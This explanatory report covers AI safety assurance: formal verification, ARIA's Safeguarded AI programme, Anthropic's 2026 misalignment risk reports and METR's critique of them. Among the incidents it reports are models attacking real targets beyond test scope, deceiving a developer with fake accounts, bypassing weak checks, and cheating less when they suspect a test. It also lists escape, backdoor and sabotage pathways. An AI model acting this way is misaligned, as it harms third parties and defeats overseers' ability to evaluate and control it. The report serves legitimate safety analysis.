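The model allows *d* to take any value in the range instead of predicting it, so the verifier has to cover every value. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for human behaviour, which is too complex to model both accurately and understandably.

It isn't enough to check that the level is below 10 metres now. At 9.5 metres with an inflow of 0.5, the tank meets the specification. But if nobody draws any water, the level will reach 9.9 metres after one minute and 10.2 after two, even if the valve starts closing at once. The engineers therefore use a quantity that allows for the time the valve needs:

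*B* = *h* + 5*v*².

This is a barrier function. Because 5*v*² is never negative, the level cannot exceed 10 while *B* is at most 10. If the valve closes as fast as it can, the next value of *B* is

*h* + (*v* − 0.1) − *d* + 5(*v* − 0.1)² = *h* + 5*v*² − 0.05 − *d*,

which is lower than before. (If *v* is already below 0.1, the valve shuts completely and *B* cannot rise.) A safe choice therefore always exists. The verifier has to show that the network always makes one, so that whenever *B* is at most 10, it is still at most 10 a minute later, whatever customers do. The network has only two inputs, *h* and *v*, so a program can divide their ranges into small boxes and calculate a limit on the network's output in each box.

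If the check succeeds and *B* starts at or below 10, the barrier function is a certificate that the tank will never overflow in the model, however long the network runs. Ammann explains that finding a certificate by hand may be hopeless for a complicated plant, but developers can train a neural network to serve as one and check it with a small, trusted program. A bad certificate fails the check, so nobody has to trust the AI system that proposed it.

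The real tank can still overflow if the valve sticks or the level sensor reads low. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a one-in-a-million chance of error per minute supports only 59 per cent confidence in a year without an overflow. For 99 per cent, the chance has to be about one in 52 million. By the 3/*n* rule for clean records, the company would need about 300 years of observations without an error, or one year from 300 similar tanks, to demonstrate that. The proof removes the need to test the network on every pattern of demand, but it assumes that the equipment behaves as modelled, and rare exceptions to that are still hard to measure.

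Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over. In the water company's case, a monitor could detect the level rising faster than the model allows and shut a second valve. The second valve is needed because the backup could not close the first if it had stuck open.

The specification is also inadequate. A network that never opens the valve satisfies it but leaves the town without water. The company could add a minimum level, but neither limit would cover whether the water is fit to drink.

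### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 means the part is missing or, for the verifier, that it gives no quantitative guarantee.

| Part | Weaker | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: a model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
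| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: a rule in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI model | 3: a hand-written formal rule for a limited property | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, short enough for people to read and check |

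They consider only verifiers at level 8 or above strong enough. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked after a finite time, and at level 9 it proves a limit on the probability of failure.

A high level for one part cannot make up for a low level in another. A level 9 proof based on a level 1 world model establishes something only about a simulator that nobody understands. The tank has a level 3 specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models built by hand to reach level 4 or 5, which seems generous here. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws, but the water company's engineers just wrote down an equation, so level 3 is a better description of their model.

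Their definition of a guarantee is also broad. When no proof is available, it includes an estimate that would become a correct limit with unlimited computing power. Such an estimate gives a reason for confidence, but it could still be wrong after any finite amount of computing.

### Dickson's objections

Tegmark and Omohundro had made stronger claims in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They described proof as the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. They wrote that the behaviour of "physical, digital, and social systems" can be modelled precisely, and that people could require even an inscrutable AI system to prove that each action it recommends is safe. Both later joined Dalrymple and colleagues' more cautious paper, which leaves open other routes to a guarantee and recommends funding testing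 alongside proof.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticises both papers. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the software, not whether the rover would land safely. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

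Dickson's main objection is that nobody has good enough world models for the worst threats. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include an AI system that verifies whether the risk from making a given DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson argues that this would require predicting the sequence's effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

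Even a perfect model needs accurate starting conditions. Researchers at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes at the same detail. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring these facts from data, with cautious allowances for what remains unknown.

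A specification can also fail to cover the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never spreads misinformation, and specifies that it makes no false statements. An authentic photograph in a misleading context would meet that specification. The developer cannot know whether an answer will be used in a private email or a political speech.

Finally, Dickson asks how anyone can tell that a proof describes the machine they are using. Checking would require a detailed inspection of the hardware, which someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot do. Ammann's plan treats this as an open problem.

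### The defenders' replies

A reader commenting on Dickson's post correctly objects that nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose such machines, but the guarantee would cover only those pathogens. They also propose the much broader check on risk, and Dickson's objection still applies to that.

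Dickson also writes that advocates mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of zero. This is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition includes limits on probability and who want the world model to represent its own uncertainty. But someone still has to justify the size of that uncertainty, which was already hard for a tank with one valve.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if the world were predictable enough for it to carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case people should be able to model the world accurately enough for a proof of safety. This argument is less convincing, because a hostile system needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan the system might try.

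The best reply in defence of guaranteed safe AI is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The list of seL4's premises shows how useful that is. But explicit assumptions can still be false, so the reply justifies writing formal models but gives little reason to expect near-certainty from them. Dickson's objections therefore defeat the claim that people can precisely model whole societies, but they still allow many proofs about kernels, valves and other systems with limited ways to fail. Dickson, too, expects verification to keep improving software and driverless cars.

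### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Dickson accepted that AI would probably help to find proofs, but expected it to help much less with models and specifications. The evidence that AI can help with proofs has since become strong. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Given only the specification, general-purpose AI models produced verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third.

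AI systems can also reproduce much of the earlier work. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) proved up to 77.6 per cent of the seL4 theorems in a benchmark. People had already decided what those theorems should state, so the result concerns only the effort of proving them.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports the largest saving. An AI agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption algorithms and the protocol that protects web connections. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 statements about the code. Supervising the agent cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand.

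These proofs are mostly weaker than the one for seL4. They establish functional correctness for selected algorithms, but show only that the rest of the code is free of run-time errors such as dividing by zero. The prover also missed several critical defects. Philipp dealt with such defects by comparing results with known answers, connecting the software to other programs and having people review the specifications. When the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them.

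Another project shows why specifications still need people's attention. Ammann reports that a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean. The team proved that compressing and then decompressing any possible file returns the original data. The proof needs no model of the outside world because it concerns only data. But the same theorem would hold for a program that left every file unchanged, so it does not show that the software makes files smaller.

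As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions. Ammann acknowledges this in a plan that funds tools to help people write and audit both.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Ammann's programme, Safeguarded AI, belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The £59 million programme started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in settings such as power grids. It hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

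In 2025, the programme cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, because general-purpose AI was improving so fast. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the competition would more likely than not have ended without a winner. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. The programme's 2026 plan concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

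The applications side now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware that people use, including code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each verified system, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The red team is a sensible addition because an attacker can exploit a false premise that the prover had no way to check.

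ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress rather than to objections like Dickson's. But the change has moved the programme towards software, where formal verification already had its best results and the system to model is mostly a computer. The cancelled round would have tested whether world models of physical systems can support useful guarantees. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme has only about a year left.

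### Proofs at an agent's boundary

One aim of ARIA's new projects is to contain AI agents, and a method published in May 2026 shows how a proof can help. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the software layer between an AI model and the outside world. The model can request only typed actions, which have a fixed format, such as a payment with an amount and a recipient. The proof assumes nothing about which action the model will choose. It shows that for every action the format allows, the layer produces only effects that comply with a stated policy.

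This extends the idea behind the office agent's database account to a whole set of actions. Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, and used AI to write the specification and the proof. The guarantee depends on all the agent's outside effects passing through the verified layer. The proof does not cover the operating system and hardware underneath, so Moon and Varshney recommend combining the method with other forms of isolation.

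Such proofs also exclude properties of content, such as truthfulness. If the office agent may email only existing customers, a proof can cover who receives each message, but not whether the delivery date in it is correct. To prove that too, the company would need a formal specification of a truthful email and a world model that included its deliveries. The company could avoid modeling deliveries by instead forbidding the agent to state anything it believes to be false, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract the AI system's beliefs.

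## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: an argument about models already in use

Nobody can yet prove that an AI model has no hidden aim, so its developer has to collect reasons to believe it has none, often while people are already using the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several such arguments since October 2025. Its staff rely on Claude to write code and generate data, so the company is already exposed to the risk if the arguments are wrong.

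### From the pilot to the August report

Anthropic made its first such argument as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an outside review by METR, which evaluates AI models.

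According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the safety case took six months and required information from hundreds of people. It was about 60 pages long and examined nine ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. It analysed Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic (2025) found that its conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.6 and again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". It claimed that Anthropic's normal training was unlikely to produce dangerous aims, that an assessment of the model had found none, and that the model could not have undermined that assessment. It also made an inability argument, that the model had limited ability to carry out long tasks or to reason without writing its reasoning down.

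In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not believe the model had dangerous aims of its own, but had seen it take misaligned actions to finish hard tasks.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. Its misalignment argument concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, "Model 2", which the company uses internally and does not plan to release. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

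The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a test that gives some indication of Model 2's abilities. Anthropic asked its models to find the causes of problems that its own researchers had already solved, excluding problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 50.3 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. The company is also less sure of such assessments than it used to be. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes its explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

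### Eight claims and a sum

In the August argument, a single computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. This holds even if nobody can observe the computation. A model that schemes briefly and then gives a harmless answer still counts as misaligned, but one that makes an honest mistake does not.

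Anthropic calls misalignment "known" if there is reason to think it probably exists, and "severe" if it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe. Pervasive misalignment occurs across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it, whereas testers could miss context-dependent misalignment because it occurs only in narrow circumstances.

The eight claims are, in slightly shortened form:

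1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Anthropic would probably prevent or limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. It is somewhat likely to do the same for unknown pervasive misalignment.
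7. The eight routes are a sufficient model of the threat.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody has deliberately engineered is low.

Claims 7 and 8 set aside harm by other routes and harm from sabotaged training. The remaining risk is a sum of three terms, for known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Each term is a product:

risk = *P* × *H* × *U*,

where *P* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *H* is the harm to expect if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Claims 2 to 6 supply the factors, in words rather than numbers.

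| Kind of misalignment | Probability (*P*) | Harm (*H*) | Share unmitigated (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low when multiplied by the harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

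Mowshowitz calls these equations accounting identities, true by definition, and doubts that anyone can measure their inputs. But they show which factor must be small for each claim to hold. In the second row, Anthropic does not estimate the harm and is only mildly confident of preventing it, so the claim depends almost entirely on the misalignment being very unlikely.

The definitions also make Claim 3 easier to support than it looks. Claim 3 does not cover a model that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, because that misalignment counts as context-dependent. Mowshowitz thinks such misalignment could be even more dangerous than the pervasive kind. It falls under Claim 4, in which Anthropic is less confident.

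### If Claim 1 is false

A covert capability is a model's ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to evaluate and control it. Claim 1 does not appear in the sum, but it supports most of the claims that do. Claim 3, for example, relies partly on Anthropic's experience that earlier models showed no severe pervasive misalignment and partly on its assessment of current models. Both are good evidence only if a misaligned model could not have hidden its misalignment.

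Claim 5 depends on it too. Anthropic argues that a model would usually have to try several times to cause a catastrophe, that it would probably be noticed at least once, and that the company could then act. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of being discovered, the chance of discovering at least one of 30 attempts would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. But a model with strong covert capabilities could wait for good opportunities, and then the calculation would not apply.

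An invented example shows how much this matters. In it, a harm of 1 is a full catastrophe, and the harm factors are the same whether or not Claim 1 is true. If Claim 1 is false, unknown misalignment is more likely, because the tests could have missed it, and in the worst case nobody prevents any of the harm.

| Kind of misalignment | Risk if Claim 1 is true | Risk if Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
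| Known | 1 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 1 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.10 |
| Unknown context-dependent | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 0.6 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.12 |
| Total | 0.01 | 0.24 |

A developer that is certain of Claim 1 would estimate the risk at 0.01. With 10 per cent doubt, the estimate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.009 + 0.024 = 0.033.

The estimate has more than tripled, and about 73 per cent of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false. If better safeguards halved the 0.01, the total would fall only to 0.0285, whereas halving the probability that Claim 1 is false would reduce it to 0.0215. With the other figures unchanged, that possibility accounts for most of the risk whenever its probability is above 4 per cent. Anthropic says only that strong covert capabilities are "unlikely", a word that many people would use for a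 10 per cent chance.

Combining several lines of evidence does not remove this problem. Claim 3 has four supporting claims. Each is that misalignment of this kind is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are supposed to show that it is "very unlikely". That would be reasonable if the four claims were independent. But if all four fail whenever Claim 1 is false, and there is a 10 per cent chance that Claim 1 is false, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that all four fail.

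The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests in which the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave. Claim 1 is therefore another inability argument, and like the others it could fail if the models sandbagged the tests or as models improve. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less so.

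According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and the first of its four stated limitations is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Much of the argument infers that a problem is probably absent because Anthropic looked for it and did not find it. Whether that is a good inference depends on how likely the search was to find the problem if it existed. Let *p* be the probability of the problem before the search, and *s* the probability that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

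*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*).

Suppose a developer starts with a 20 per cent chance that its model has pervasive misalignment, then searches for it and finds nothing. If the search would detect such misalignment 95 times in 100, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. If it would do so only half the time, the probability falls to about 11 per cent. If the model can reliably hide from the search, the chance of detection, *s*, is close to zero and the probability stays at about 20 per cent. These are roughly the probabilities for pervasive misalignment in the invented example, and they differ only because *s* differs.

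In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to estimate *s* for a real search, to find out whether Claude had ever broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

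Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, first scanning them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The second result is much better evidence than the first, partly because the search covered far more, and partly because it found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. A search with a 47 per cent chance of finding each incident would find all four only 5 per cent of the time. Finding all four therefore suggests that the search finds at least about half of such incidents, but not that it finds nearly all of them. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, and a different type of incident might be harder to find. A hidden aim would be harder still, because it need not leave anything as recognisable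 as a web address.

The August report discloses another problem that had gone undetected. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company ran these chats without the filters for eleven months. The August report also downgraded a safety verdict from February. Anthropic acknowledged that finding one such problem makes other undiscovered problems more likely, which is the right lesson to draw about *s*.

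On 4 August, AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked real targets while attempting a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report, and it acknowledged this in its discussion of Claim 2. This was better than the treatment of Hazard H73 on the Nimrod, because readers knew about the gap. But a known doubt was still open, so the case was incomplete by Bloomfield and Rushby's standard.

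The review followed in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of AISI's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

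None of this was a catastrophe, so it does not refute Claim 2, which concerns only catastrophic harm, but it does make the claim somewhat harder to accept. In August, Anthropic attributed its models' known misbehaviour mostly to trying too hard to complete a task. That may explain the attacks, but an agent that will deceive strangers to complete a small task might do more damage when given a larger one.

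### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness lowers the value of *s*. Anthropic argues that this only partly undermines its assessment. Mowshowitz expects the effect to be much larger in the case that matters, when the model is dangerously misaligned and therefore has a reason to behave differently in tests.

Recent Claude models often recognise when they are being tested. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects Anthropic's own figures on this. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states to review transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a definite choice it made.

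| Model | Share of transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a higher figure. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two percentages measure different things. A model can wonder whether it is in a test without changing its behaviour, which would raise AISI's figure but not Anthropic's.

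Neither figure shows whether the model behaves better as a result, or by how much. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how common evaluation awareness is but gives little or no estimate of its effect. An ideal model would behave the same whether or not it suspected a test, so its awareness would not weaken the evidence.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.

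Suppose that a model cheats 7 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 34 per cent of the time when it does not. If it recognises 96 per cent of a developer's tests, the developer will measure

0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34 ≈ 8 per cent,

less than a quarter of the rate to expect in real use. The developer might also conclude that it had trained a much more honest model than the last one. The experiment took only a couple of days and its comparison used a single task, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. The 34 per cent could also be too low, because the model may have suspected a test without being told.

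Anthropic's August report describes a similar result from its own experiment. Researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, including cheating. On one set of impossible coding tasks, the model cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the exercise as a test for cheating, and its reasoning often showed that it was doing what it thought the test rewarded. Before this training, presenting the exercise that way made no significant difference. The trained model still seemed well behaved in settings with no score or grader, so a developer who tested it only there would have missed a habit that the training had produced.

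According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a situation like the AISI incident. The two explanations are better training and evaluation awareness.

Evaluation awareness is a weaker reason to discount bad behaviour than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated too, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one, and evaluation awareness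 weakens an argument that depends mostly on passed tests more than it weakens an argument that a model is dangerous.

Training can also spoil the assessment without the model being aware of it. A developer that knows what it will measure tends to train its models, directly or indirectly, to do well on that measure. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have distorted its results much, but Mowshowitz is more worried, as was Claude, which Anthropic had asked to review the risk assessment. A favourable review from Claude would have been poor evidence, since the assessment is about whether Claude is trustworthy, but people can check a specific criticism for themselves.

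### Harm outside the eight pathways

Claim 7 does for this argument what the completeness side claim did for the office agent. Anthropic's eight pathways to catastrophe are almost the same as those in its February report. A model could:

- make too little effort across safety research in general;
- undermine particular pieces of safety research;
- hide backdoors in code for a future misaligned model to use;
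- poison the training data of future models;
- copy itself out of the company and operate independently;
- keep running inside the company without authorisation;
- undermine research at other AI developers;
- undermine decisions in major governments.

Anthropic argues that these eight dangers are the ones it could think of after careful work, and that for each one the harm is unlikely or the company could detect and limit it. Mowshowitz considers the list useful but rejects Anthropic's use of it, "where ruling these out rules out everything else too". He thinks that showing the company can deal with these eight would be good evidence about other dangers only if the eight were like a "held out test set", examples that nobody had seen while preparing. Anthropic chose these eight and then worked on defences against them, so it should be better prepared for them than for anything else.

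He also objects that Anthropic often explains why the clearest form of a danger is unlikely, then infers that the danger as a whole is unlikely, even though other forms may be more likely.

The objection is strongest for harm that a model causes by accident. In February, Anthropic's description of the threat included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but the August definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, so the sum omits any harm from them. Mowshowitz points out that much of the damage in the events that led to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. He also cites the AI researcher Nate Soares's example that an AI system that is not itself misaligned could produce a misaligned one by carelessly starting other agents or training a new model.

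A narrow definition is defensible if another part of the safety argument covers accidents, since carelessness and hidden aims need different remedies. But a reader who sees only the rating could easily assume it covers both.

Anthropic's stated limitations overlap with many of Mowshowitz's other objections. Besides covert capabilities, the company lists three:

- Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz agrees strongly, because a model clever enough to see that a plan would fail will not try it until the plan is likely to work. Years of good behaviour by weaker models would then be a poor guide to stronger ones, which weakens one of the supports for Claim 3.
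- Evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The figures published since August make this limitation more important.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects. Mowshowitz thinks the evidence for Claim 4 amounts to little more than the company's past experience.

The four do not include the possibility of a ninth pathway. This is a serious omission, because Anthropic could be right about every factor in its sum and still miss a catastrophe that happens through another pathway.

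Mowshowitz also disputes Claim 6, because he sees little reason to expect that the company would have prevented harm from any pervasive misalignment that nobody had detected. On Claim 8, he notes that it is not enough to show that few people want a catastrophe, because someone could tamper with a model for a limited purpose and cause far more damage than they intended.

### "Very low" or "low"

Anthropic judged that its claims together still implied a very low risk from the eight pathways. It rated the risk "low" instead because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. The Hugging Face breach, for instance, had reduced its confidence that severe misalignment arises only when researchers deliberately train for it. The higher rating therefore reflects doubt about the argument more than a change in any of its factors. Similarly, most of the risk in the invented example came from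 the chance that Claim 1 was false.

Mowshowitz thinks an overall rating of "very low" could not be justified, because Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He also found the whole argument less reassuring than he had expected. Since a strong argument would have made him more confident that the risk was low, this weaker one made him less confident, and he leaned towards "medium".

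It is hard to say who is right, because Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium". A numerical limit, such as Buhl and colleagues' illustrative one in ten million per year, would give the two sides a specific claim to dispute, although nobody could yet justify so precise a figure for a hidden aim. In November, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with Anthropic that misalignment risk was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

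## METR's review of an Anthropic risk argument: a conclusion accepted and its support rejected

Mowshowitz had to judge Anthropic's August argument from the published report, but METR has reviewed several of the company's arguments with access to some of the unpublished evidence. Its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this".

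### The February argument

Anthropic gave three reasons to worry about AI models that can do most research and development. Technology might advance so fast that it upsets the balance of power within or between countries. Models with dangerous goals could use the new technology to cause unlimited harm. If models automated AI research, AI might improve so quickly that many other risks would arrive sooner.

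The case for low risk was an inability argument with four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so.
2. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so a model that cannot automate it cannot automate them either.
3. A model that cannot fully automate research poses little risk of this kind.
4. Anthropic's other models were less capable, so the same was true of them.

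Anthropic's tests gave little support to the first step. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. In another, it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have needed a score below 0.6 to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic thought the model might be approaching that level on well-defined tasks with clear success criteria.

The first step therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who were asked whether better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought this more likely than not. Staff said the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per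 cent, with a median of 100 per cent.

### What the survey could show

At first, eleven of the staff said a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with the five who had not said it was unlikely and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR classed this as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. A single answer makes little difference to the total, but the phrase "none of the participants" left out that almost a third of them had first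 said the opposite.

Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could only move the result towards safety. If a fifth of the staff had misread the question, about two of the 11 who said "unlikely" would have misread it too, and their answers would have gone uncorrected. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

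The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have chosen it while putting the chance at 40 per cent, which is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1 per cent", or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the staff's answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, and its introduction described the survey as a main input to deciding whether the model required that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor issues.

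People are also bad at judging how AI affects their own work, and more respondents would not have solved that problem. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. METR especially doubted that staff who had not used a model for long could judge the most it might achieve with better tools.

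### Acceleration without full automation

METR's most important objection was to the third step. If AI systems write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still decide what to study, research could be much faster without being fully automated.

A simple calculation shows by how much. If a share *f* of research time goes on carrying out the work, and AI makes that part *s* times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

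1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

If carrying out the work takes 80 per cent of research time and AI makes that part 20 times as fast, research overall speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.04), or about 4.2. A model could therefore quadruple the pace of research while failing Anthropic's test for full automation. If experiments had to wait for scarce computing power, so that carrying out the work became only twice as fast, the factor would be about 1.7.

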